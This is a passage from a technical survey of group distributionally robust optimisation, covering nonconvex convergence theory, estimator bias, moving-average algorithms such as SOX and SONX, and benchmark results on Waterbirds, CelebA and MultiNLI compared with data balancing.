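If f is L-weakly convex and μ is below 1/L, then f(v) + ‖v − w‖²/(2μ) has a single minimiser over v, the proximal point ŵ. The Moreau envelope of f is then smooth, and its gradient at w is (w − ŵ)/μ.

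This gradient is also a subgradient of f at ŵ. Because ŵ minimises the bracket, some subgradient g of f at ŵ must cancel the slope of the quadratic term, so g + (ŵ − w)/μ = 0 and g = (w − ŵ)/μ. If the envelope gradient at w has norm at most ε, it follows that

- ŵ lies within με of w, and
- f has a subgradient of norm at most ε at ŵ.

For μ ≤ 1, this makes w nearly ε-stationary. The proximal point is also no worse than w, since v = w is one of the candidates in the minimum and so f(ŵ) ≤ f(w). For |x| with μ = 0.5, the envelope is x² within 0.5 of the kink:

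| x | Slope of \|x\| | Proximal point | Envelope | Envelope gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.08 |

The training algorithm never computes the envelope, which appears only in the proof. Davis and Drusvyatskiy analysed the stochastic subgradient method, which is SGD with subgradients in place of gradients. With μ = 1/(2L) and step size η, they showed that each step lowers the envelope on average by at least

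(η/2)‖∇f_μ(w)‖² − η²LG²

where G² bounds the mean squared norm of the sampled subgradients. The envelope can fall only by a finite amount in total. Over T steps with η proportional to 1/√T, the average squared envelope gradient is therefore of order 1/√T, and reaching ε takes order ε⁻⁴ steps, as in the smooth case. The result holds on average for a model picked at random from the training run, which is not how people choose a model in practice.

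The definition of stationarity varies between papers. Guo and Yang use the nearly ε-stationary definition above, as does *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead calls w ε-stationary if the envelope gradient with μ = 1/(2L) has expected norm at most ε, which allows a distance of ε/(2L) to the proximal point. Guarantees under the two definitions can be compared by their powers of ε but not by their constants.

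### Why sampled losses bias both objectives

Davis and Drusvyatskiy's theorem requires subgradient estimates that are correct on average. These are hard to get for group DRO because both objectives are compositional, meaning that they apply a nonlinear function to an expected loss. The function is (ℓ_i − s)_+ for CVaR and exp(ℓ_i/λ) for KL.

Suppose a group's sampled loss is 0 or 2 with equal chance, so its mean is 1. With s = 1, the true value of (ℓ_i − s)_+ is 0, but single samples give 0 or 1, which average 0.5. With λ = 1, the true exponential is 2.72, but single samples give 1 or 7.39, which average 4.19. Both functions are convex in the group's loss, so by Jensen's inequality single-sample estimates are never too low on average.

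The model's gradient is wrong too. If s = 1.2, the group is below the threshold and should contribute nothing, yet half the single samples exceed s. The model would then keep receiving updates from this group's hardest examples. Averaged over many steps, it would be minimising

s + (1/K) Σ E(ℓ(w; z) − s)_+

where z is a random example from group i. This is CVaR over single examples, with the groups in equal proportions. The same substitution in the KL objective puts the exponential weights on single examples. Plugging in single samples therefore turns group DRO into example-level DRO, which is what Oren and colleagues were trying to get away from when garbled sentences dominated their training.

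Averaging the losses in a batch before applying the function reduces the error:

| Batch size | CVaR term, true value 0 | KL term, true value 2.72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.19 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 3.08 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 2.73 |

The CVaR error shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the batch size, and the KL error shrinks as 1/m. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives general bounds with the same pattern. The bias is at most Cσ/√m if the outer function has slope at most C, and at most Sσ²/(2m) if that slope also changes at a rate of at most S. The exponential meets the second condition when the losses are bounded, but the CVaR function does not because it has a kink.

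Reducing the bias with large batches takes many samples. Hu, Zhang and colleagues bound the squared envelope gradient after T steps by a term of order 1/√T plus a multiple of the bias. Reducing this bound to order ε² takes order ε⁻⁴ steps and a bias of order ε². A bias that small requires batches of order ε⁻⁴ samples with a kink and ε⁻² without one, so the total number of samples is of order ε⁻⁸ and ε⁻⁶ respectively.

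Another way to avoid the bias is to keep the group weights p as variables and update them by gradient ascent while updating the model w by gradient descent. For fixed p, the sum Σ p_i ℓ_i(w) is linear in the group losses, so sampled losses give unbiased gradients for both updates. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) analyses this method with much larger steps for p than for w, since equal step sizes can lead to cycling or divergence. Its bound for the stochastic version is also of order ε⁻⁸. The analysis is difficult partly because p may be far from the best response to the current model, and the update to w may then not be in a descent direction for the worst-case loss.

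### Moving-average estimates

A cheaper way to estimate a group's loss is to reuse old samples. The SOX algorithm, from *Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization* (2022), stores a number u_i for each group and updates it whenever it samples that group:

u_i ← (1 − β) u_i + β ℓ(w; z_i)

Here β lies between 0 and 1, and ℓ(w; z_i) is the loss on a new example or the mean loss on a small batch. The algorithm uses u_i in place of ℓ_i(w) inside the nonlinear function.

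The estimate has two errors. It is noisy because each update uses few examples, and it lags because the older losses came from earlier models. Suppose that single samples have standard deviation 1, as in the example above, and that training lowers the group's true loss by 0.01 per step. If the algorithm samples the group at every step, the errors settle at these levels:

| β | Standard deviation of the noise | Lag |
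| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

With β = 0.1, the estimate is as noisy as one from a fresh batch of 19 examples, but it needs only one new example per step. With β = 0.01, the noise is lower still, but the estimate is useless because it is almost a full unit too high. If the loss fell 100 times more slowly, the estimate would be only 0.01 too high. An algorithm that uses a small β must therefore also take small steps.

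Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization via Multi-block-Single-probe Estimator*, prove a general bound that separates the two errors. Let E_t be the expected squared error at step t, summed over all N groups, and suppose that the algorithm samples B groups per step. If no group loss changes faster than C per unit of movement in w, then

E_t ≤ (1 − βB/(2N)) E_{t−1} + Bβ²σ² + (5N²C²/(βB)) × (mean squared movement of w)

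The first term is what remains of the old error. The second is new noise, which shrinks with β, and the third is lag, which grows as β shrinks. Sampling fewer groups increases the lag, because the estimates for the unsampled groups stay fixed while the model changes.

When the outer function is smooth, SOX needs on the order of Nε⁻⁴ samples for nonconvex losses. This rate matches the lower bound in its dependence on ε, and SOX achieves it without large batches. The rate does not apply to CVaR, because the CVaR function has a kink and so is not smooth.

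Jiang and colleagues reduce the lag by adding a correction to each update:

γ [ ℓ(w_t; z_i) − ℓ(w_{t−1}; z_i) ]

The correction evaluates the same example under the new and old models and shifts the estimate by γ times the difference. If the algorithm samples every group at every step, γ = 1 − β removes the average lag. If it samples only B of the N groups, the correction must also account for the steps that a group missed, so γ becomes (N − B)/(B(1 − β)) + 1 − β. With ten groups, one sampled per step, and β = 0.1, γ is 10.9. With a similar correction for the gradient, and the stronger smoothness assumption on sampled gradients, the rate improves to Nε⁻³. The method has to evaluate the model twice on every example.

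### A stationary point can have a high worst-group loss

None of these rates bounds the worst-group loss. For instance, a single ReLU neuron with one weight w predicts max(0, wx) and is trained with squared error on two groups. Every example in the first group has x = 1 and label 1, and every example in the second has x = 2 and label 2. The weight w = 1 fits both groups perfectly. At w = −1, the neuron outputs zero for every example, and the group losses are 1 and 4. Small changes to w leave the output at zero, so both group gradients are zero. The point w = −1 is therefore exactly stationary for ERM, CVaR and KL, even though its worst-group loss is 4 and w = 1 achieves 0.

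A theorem about stationarity also does not establish whether ordinary ERM would have found a model with a lower worst-group loss. Only experiments can determine this for a given dataset.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove a stronger result for models of this one-neuron form. Their model predicts σ(w·x), where σ is a known activation function and x has d coordinates. The training objective is group DRO with squared error, either without a penalty or with a penalty such as KL on the group weights. The labels may contain arbitrary errors. They assume the following:

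- **Activation.** σ is convex, never decreases and is zero at zero. Its slope has an upper limit, and for positive inputs it also stays above some positive constant. ReLU qualifies.
- **Tails.** In every group and every direction, the probability that an input extends further than r falls at least as fast as exp(−r/B), for a constant B and all r ≥ 1.
- **Margin.** For every possible w, each group has enough inputs that clearly activate the neuron, and these inputs vary in every direction. Formally, the mean of xxᵀ, counting only inputs with w·x ≥ γ‖w‖, is at least ζ in every direction, for positive constants γ and ζ.

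Gaussian inputs satisfy the last two conditions. The two-group example above violates the margin condition, because all its inputs are positive and none of them activates a neuron with w = −1.

Let w* be the best weight vector for the objective and OPT its worst-group loss. With high probability, the algorithm returns a vector ŵ with

‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C × OPT + ε

for a constant C that does not depend on the number of groups or on d. Cao and colleagues use this to bound the loss of ŵ on the mixture of groups that is worst for w*, again by a constant times OPT plus a multiple of ε. The steps of that argument hold for each group separately, so they bound the worst-group loss of ŵ as well. Without a penalty, OPT is the lowest worst-group loss that any such neuron can reach. If some neuron fits every group perfectly, OPT is zero and the algorithm can get as close to it as desired. The total number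 of samples is of order Nd/ε², up to logarithms, which matches the best rate for convex group DRO. It is not comparable with the ε⁻⁴ yardstick, since ε here measures squared distance to w* and not the size of a gradient.

The algorithm avoids dead regions like the one at w = −1 by replacing the slope of σ in the true gradient with its upper limit. For ReLU, the update direction therefore comes from 2(σ(w·x) − y)x even where the neuron is inactive. In the two-group example, this would push w upwards from −1, although the theorem does not apply there.

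The guarantee's weak point is the constant factor on OPT, which is about 10¹² in the proof when all the problem's constants are set to one. Cao and colleagues did not try to optimise this factor and expect that it can be improved, but no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce it to one in this setting, even with a single group.

An earlier paper, *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024), proves a bound of the same form for shifts over single examples. That bound needs the margin condition only at w*, but also needs a large enough penalty on the weights, which the group version does not need. Both results apply to a single neuron. The group proof depends on the convexity of σ and on the margin condition, and neither has an obvious counterpart in a network with several layers.

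## Online group DRO on labelled image and text groups

The evidence for group DRO on deep networks is experimental. In the best-known experiments, Sagawa and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on data in which a superficial cue usually predicts the label. In their bird photographs, for example, the background usually matches the bird's habitat. Each group combines one label with one value of the cue, such as waterbirds on a land background. A classifier that relies on the cue does well on average but badly on the groups where the cue predicts the wrong label.

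### The update steps

The algorithm starts with equal weights, p_i = 1/N, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group i uniformly at random and draw an example z from it.
2. Multiply p_i by exp(η_p ℓ(w; z)), where η_p is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the model by w ← w − η_w p_i ∇ℓ(w; z), where η_w is the model's step size.

Suppose there are four groups, η_p is 0.1 and the sampled example has a loss of 2. Step 2 multiplies the weight of the example's group by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. After step 3, that group's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.289 and the other three each fall to 0.237. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues used small batches of examples and added momentum to the model updates. An epoch (one pass over the training data) took at most 5% longer than with ordinary SGD.

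Oren and colleagues' earlier algorithm set the group weights to their worst-case values at each step, using running estimates of the losses. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their algorithm changes the weights gradually, which made training more stable and allowed a convergence proof.

The algorithm targets the plain worst-group loss rather than the KL objective, despite the exponential in step 2. If the model is held fixed and every group is updated t times, the weights are proportional to exp(η_p t ℓ_i). This is the KL formula with λ = 1/(η_p t), so λ shrinks towards zero as training goes on. In the earlier example with five groups, η_p = 0.01 gives the worst group a weight of 0.68 after 200 updates and 0.999 after 1,000. Each update limits the KL divergence from the previous weights, but a method for the KL objective would also need to pull the weights back towards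 equality. One way to do this is to replace p_i in step 2 by p_i raised to the power 1 − η_p λ before multiplying by the exponential. With a fixed model, the weights then settle at values proportional to exp(ℓ_i/λ).

### What the convex theory guarantees

Sagawa and colleagues proved a convergence rate for convex losses. They assume that every loss lies between 0 and B, that gradients have norm at most G, and that the parameters stay in a convex set of vectors with norm at most R. Let w̄ be the average of the models from T steps. On average over the random draws, its worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

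2N √( 10(R²G² + B² log N) / T )

Each step uses one example, so reducing the excess worst-group loss to ε takes on the order of N² log N / ε² examples. The nonconvex guarantees in the previous section do not bound this excess loss.

The proof treats training as a repeated game over the function L(w, p) = Σ p_i ℓ_i(w). One player chooses a model w_t each round to make L small, and the other chooses weights p_t to make it large. A player's regret is how much worse it did over all T rounds than with the best single choice in hindsight. Write V for the average of L(w_t, p_t), p̄ for the average weights, and r_w and r_p for the two regrets divided by T. Then

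worst-group loss of w̄ ≤ max over p of (1/T) Σ L(w_t, p) = V + r_p

V = r_w + min over w of L(w, p̄) ≤ r_w + lowest possible worst-group loss

The first inequality holds because, when the loss is convex, the loss of an average model is at most the average of the models' losses. The second holds because a weighted average of group losses is never larger than the largest one. Together they bound the gap by r_w + r_p. On convex problems, gradient descent and the exponential update both have total regret of order √T, so the gap shrinks as 1/√T.

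This argument fails for neural networks. The average of several networks can be much worse than any of them, as McMahan and colleagues found with digit recognition. Gradient descent can also converge to a poor stationary point, like the dead neuron in the previous section, and its regret then grows linearly in T. A better optimiser would not fix the argument in general, because the argument implies that the robust model minimises the weighted loss for some fixed weights, and Sagawa and colleagues' example with two data points has no such weights. Nonconvex convergence guarantees are instead for reaching stationary points. For stochastic problems whose objective, like this one, is concave in the weights, *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) lists sample complexities from ε⁻⁶ to ε⁻⁸.

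### Fewer samples, and the lower bound

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, removed a factor of N from the convex rate. They attribute this factor to the uniform sampling in step 1. An algorithm that observes one group per step must multiply that group's loss by N to make the estimate correct on average, and the error bound grows with these larger estimates. Their first method draws one example from every group at each step, which reduces the total number of examples to order N log N / ε².

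Their second method reaches the same order with a single example per step. It picks group i with probability p_i, so the model's gradient needs no further weighting. The weights are harder to update because the algorithm sees only the loss of the group it picked, which makes this a bandit problem. The usual correction divides the observed loss by p_i, but the result is very large when p_i is tiny. Zhang and colleagues instead divide by p_i + γ for a small positive γ, which limits the estimate's size but adds a little bias.

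Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) introduced the bandit approach in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*. They originally stated a rate of N/ε², but Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The regret bound compared the algorithm with weights fixed in advance, but the worst weights for the final model depend on what happened during training. The 2025 revision, renamed *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, proves a rate of N log N / ε² for the worst-group loss. It keeps the N/ε² rate only for the loss under one fixed set of optimal weights.

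Soma and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs at least order N/ε² examples on some convex problems. In their construction, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1. The last group has expected loss ½ + δθ and every other group has ½ + δ(1 − θ), where the ½ comes from a fair coin that adds 0 or 1 to each observed loss. The best θ is ½. If one of the other groups instead has a coin that lands on 1 with probability ½ + δ, the best θ is 1. Any θ is at least δ/4 worse than optimal in one of these two cases, so the algorithm has to tell the cases apart. Detecting a bias of δ takes order 1/δ² flips, and the biased coin could belong to any of N − 1 groups.

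The improvement matters mainly when there are many groups. With all the constants in the two bounds set to one, reaching a gap of 0.1 with four groups takes about 153,000 examples under Sagawa and colleagues' bound and 38,000 under Zhang and colleagues' bound. With 64 groups, it takes about 85 million and 1.3 million. Experiments by Soma and colleagues on linear classifiers fit this pattern. Their methods converged faster than the original algorithm on census data with six groups, and on synthetic data their advantage grew as the number of groups rose from 10 to 100.

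The lower bound is for the hardest problems, and easier ones may need less data. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* develops algorithms that sample mainly from the most difficult groups.

*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives another way to reduce the computation, for minimising the worst-group loss on a fixed training set. Its method periodically computes the exact gradient on the whole dataset and uses it to cancel noise in the steps between. With n̄ examples per group on average, the computation is of order N√(n̄ log N)/ε, which is lower than N log N / ε² once ε is below √(log N / n̄). For the bird dataset described next, that threshold is about 0.03, ignoring constants. Such precision on the training loss is of little use there, because the smallest group has only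 56 examples and the test loss may differ from the training loss by far more than 0.03.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. Only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women.

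In MultiNLI, the model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with such a word and 30% of the other pairs.

| Dataset | Groups | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 4,795 | 3,498 landbirds on land | 56 waterbirds on land |
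| CelebA | 4 | 162,770 | 71,629 women without blond hair | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 206,175 | 67,376 entailments without negation | 1,521 entailments with negation |

They started from pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained each with ERM and with group DRO in up to three ways. Standard training used the usual settings and ran until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. A second set of runs on the image datasets had a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameter norm to the loss. They raised the multiple from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. For BERT, stronger penalties did not help. The third option was early stopping, after one epoch for images (instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA) and three for text (instead of 20). The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

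| Training | Dataset | ERM average | Group DRO average | ERM worst group | Group DRO worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
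| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Both methods reached at least 99% accuracy on every group in the training data, so their poor test accuracy on the worst group was a failure to generalise. Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO gained 17 points there even though both methods fitted the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues do not explain this gain.

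With a strong penalty or early stopping, neither method could fit all the training data, and they differed in which groups they fit well. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group fell to 35.7%, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. Generalisation gaps were much smaller than without this regularisation, so high training accuracy on a group mostly carried over to the test set.

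Regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on images, so comparing the two methods within one row exaggerates the benefit of group DRO there. With each method at its best setting, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is higher by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was between one and three points lower than ERM's on CelebA and MultiNLI.

Hyperparameters were also easier to tune on Waterbirds than on most real problems. Sagawa and colleagues could place birds on any background, so they split each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the validation and test sets. They warn that choosing hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy would be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set.

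### Why weights fade when a model fits everything

When a network classifies an example correctly with high confidence, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are both close to zero. Once this is true of every training example, all the group losses are close to zero, and so is any weighted average of them. The model is then nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO.

For linear models with squared loss, the group weights do not affect which perfect fit training reaches. Suppose that the model predicts w·x, has more parameters than there are examples, and starts at w = 0. The gradient on one example is 2(w·x − y)x, a multiple of its input x, so w is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, whatever the group weights are. If two such sums both fit every example, their difference d satisfies d·x = 0 for every training input x. Since d is also a weighted sum of those inputs, d·d = 0, so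 d = 0 and the two sums are equal. ERM and group DRO therefore end at the same model if both reach zero training loss.

Experiments suggest the same is true of deep networks, although they are not linear. Sagawa and colleagues cite Byrd and Lipton (2019), who found that importance weights (fixed weights on training examples) have little effect on neural networks trained without regularisation. This is a serious objection to using group DRO with default settings. It can be answered by regularising the model until it can no longer fit all the training data, and the results on CelebA and MultiNLI support this approach.

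*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses synthetic data to illustrate how a model can fit the training data and still fail on a minority. The data have one feature that always indicates the right class, a stronger one that is correct only for the majority groups, and 1,200 noise features. An ERM classifier uses the stronger feature for the majority and memorises the minority examples by their noise. New minority examples have different noise, so the classifier gets them wrong. Giving the minority more weight helps at first, but the benefit fades as training continues.

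### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of this gap to each group's training loss:

min over w of max over i of [ training loss of group i + C/√n_i ]

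Here n_i is the number of training examples in group i, and C is a constant to tune. The added term does not depend on w, so it leaves each group's gradient unchanged and would have no effect in ERM. In group DRO, it affects only which group counts as the worst, and so how much weight each group receives.

With C = 2 on Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The small group therefore keeps gaining weight even when its training loss is somewhat lower than the others'. C = 2 gave the best worst-group validation accuracy, while C = 4 favoured the small groups too much at the expense of the large ones.

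Combined with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The 1/√n_i form is a rule of thumb based on generalisation bounds, and C has to account for everything else that affects overfitting.

### Does simple balancing work as well?

A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often and train as usual. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO. They tuned the penalty and stopping time for each method, and also tuned the size adjustment for group DRO. Equal sampling reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. ERM reached 63.7% and 47.8%, so balancing alone accounted for most of the improvement. On MultiNLI, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and far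 below group DRO's 77.7%. It seemed to put too much emphasis on the rarest group, whereas group DRO can reduce a group's weight once that group's loss is low.

Idrissi and colleagues pressed the objection further with a larger search. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, repeated each five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Besides equal sampling, they tested subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. They also used CivilComments, the toxic comments from WILDS, with four coarse groups. Worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, were:

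| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling of groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

ERM scores 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA here than in the original experiments. The wider search probably explains much of this gain, which would mean that poor tuning of ERM inflated group DRO's original advantage. Group DRO's lead on Waterbirds is now 1.6 points, less than the 3.4-point standard deviation across its repeated runs.

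Among the three methods that use group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Without that dataset, subsampling has a higher mean than group DRO, 82.2% against 81.3%, even though it keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images. It also trained about seven times faster than group DRO.

The linear argument above suggests why discarding data can work when the effect of weights fades during training. Weighting an example does not affect which perfect fit training reaches, but removing it changes what the model has to fit. In the synthetic example, subsampling breaks the link between the unreliable feature and the class, so the classifier learns the reliable feature, and longer training does not undo this. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for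 support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Discarding examples to balance the groups lowers the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails.

MultiNLI remains the strongest evidence for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the cue, a negation word, appears in just 7% of the sentence pairs and so helps the classifier on only a small part of the data. Cutting each of the six groups to 1,521 examples also discards 96% of the training set, which may do more harm on a language task than on bird photographs. Their advice to try subsampling first seems sound for datasets like the two image collections. When the groups differ in difficulty as well as size, group DRO is worth the extra training time.

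### The need for group labels

People usually have to supply the group labels for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues tested how exact these labels must be by repeating the CelebA experiment without the gender label. They instead used a related label, whether the person wears lipstick, and four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses, which split the data into 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO can therefore improve worst-group accuracy even with inexact labels, at least when one of them is closely related to the correct label.

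Some methods don't need group labels for the training data. Just Train Twice first trains a model briefly with ERM, then trains a second one with the examples the first misclassified repeated many times, on the theory that these examples come mostly from minority groups. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, its mean worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, hardly better than ERM's 73.5%. Sampling the classes equally, which needs only class labels, reached 76.2%.

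All of these results depended on group labels in the validation set, which is much smaller than the training set. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points to 65.6% for group DRO, by 10.4 points to 68.4% for subsampling, and by 15.6 points to 57.9% for ERM. If the labelling budget is limited, the validation set should therefore be labelled first.

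A separate model trained on a small labelled set can also estimate the groups of the remaining examples. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) describes one such method, PG-DRO (Ghosal and Li, 2023), in which the model predicts the cue. If it gives a waterbird image a 70% chance of having a land background, the image counts 0.7 towards waterbirds on land and 0.3 towards waterbirds on water. Group DRO then runs on the resulting group losses. Shen and colleagues instead adjust the group predictor during training so that the final classifier does well on the worst validation group. The predictor does not have to be accurate, but the validation set still needs group labels.

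### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Group DRO is still a standard baseline, although newer methods often beat it on these benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tuned all competing methods, including group DRO, by random search on worst-group accuracy. Its own method, which regularises the network's internal representation, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other image datasets. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also uses group DRO as a baseline.

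Another common baseline in these papers is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network with ERM and then retrains only its last layer on group-balanced data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* compared DFR with group DRO on small datasets, most with 800 training examples. Group DRO generally corrected the reliance on misleading cues more fully and had higher average accuracy across the groups on most datasets, probably because it can change every layer, whereas DFR reuses the features ERM learned. Group DRO took longer to converge, but no run exceeded two hours.

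*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes group DRO as highly sensitive early in training to the random initialisation and to noisy examples from minority groups. The paper therefore keeps the group weights equal for the first few epochs and starts the exponential updates once the classifier has stabilised.

In *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the original claim for group DRO, that its solution should not depend on the mix of groups in the training data. They trained on synthetic data from two sources and varied the first source's share from 10% to 90%. ERM's worst-case loss changed with the mix, while group DRO's remained stable. A variant that also uses unlabelled data from the deployment setting had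 a lower worst-case loss than either, but the comparison favours this variant because it minimises the loss being measured.

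## Averaging the worst groups on one machine with SONX and SONEX

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm has a convergence rate only for convex losses. SONX and its successor SONEX have guarantees for nonconvex losses too, and they minimise the CVaR objective in its threshold form. Both run on one machine that can sample from every group. They store the threshold s and a running estimate of each group's loss instead of group weights.

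### The objective as a finite sum

The CVaR objective can be written as an average over all N groups:

s + (1/N) Σ f(ℓ_i(w) − s), with f(u) = (N/K)(u)_+

The function f, called a hinge, is flat below zero and has slope N/K above it. If only the worst 15% of the groups count, the slope is 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7. Because the objective is an average, an algorithm can estimate it from a few randomly chosen groups at each step, which saves a great deal of computation when there are a thousand groups.

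The bias from sampled losses remains, so both methods keep a moving-average estimate u_i of each group's loss.

### SONX

Hu, Zhu and Yang (2023), in *Non-Smooth Weakly-Convex Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization*, introduced SONX for a class of problems that includes this one. For the CVaR objective, each step does the following:

1. Sample B₁ groups, and B₂ examples from each of them.
2. Average f′(u_i − s) ∇ℓ_i(w; z_i) over the sampled groups, where z_i is the batch from group i. The slope f′ is N/K if u_i exceeds s and zero otherwise.
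3. Move w against this average by a step of size η, and take a similar gradient step for s.
4. Update u_i for the sampled groups, using the moving average with Jiang and colleagues' correction. Leave the other estimates unchanged.

Step 2 uses the estimates from before the new batch arrived, so the examples that supply a group's gradient do not affect whether the group counts as one of the worst.

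The convergence proof assumes that the group losses are weakly convex, the sampled losses have bounded slope, and the noise in the losses and gradients has bounded variance. It also assumes that f is nondecreasing, as the hinge is, because a decreasing f would flip the loss's kinks into a kind that weak convexity doesn't allow. The theorem covers group losses with kinks that weak convexity allows, but it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

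Under these assumptions, SONX reaches a nearly ε-stationary point in

T = O( N ε⁻⁶ / (B₁√B₂) )

steps. The exponent depends on how accurate the loss estimates must be. If u_i lies on the wrong side of s, the slope is wrong by the full N/K. But this can happen only when the true loss is within |u_i − ℓ_i| of the threshold, so the mistake does limited harm. The proof bounds the harm by a multiple of |u_i − ℓ_i|. Progress depends on the squared gradient of the Moreau envelope, so this error must be of order ε².

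The estimates have averaging rate β. Their noise is of order √(β/B₂), so β must be of order B₂ε⁴. Their lag is of order Nη/(B₁√β), which then limits η to order B₁√B₂ ε⁴/N. Each step lowers the envelope by roughly ηε², and dividing the total possible decrease by this amount gives the rate.

Without the correction to the moving average, the rate is ε⁻⁸. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier methods that update explicit weights need nested loops to achieve a comparable ε⁻⁶ rate.

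SONX takes plain gradient steps, whereas people usually train deep networks with momentum (a running average of past gradients) or with Adam, which also adapts the step size of each parameter. Averaging past gradients helps only if the gradient changes gradually as the parameters change. At a kink the gradient jumps, so an old gradient can differ greatly from the current one.

### Smoothing the hinge

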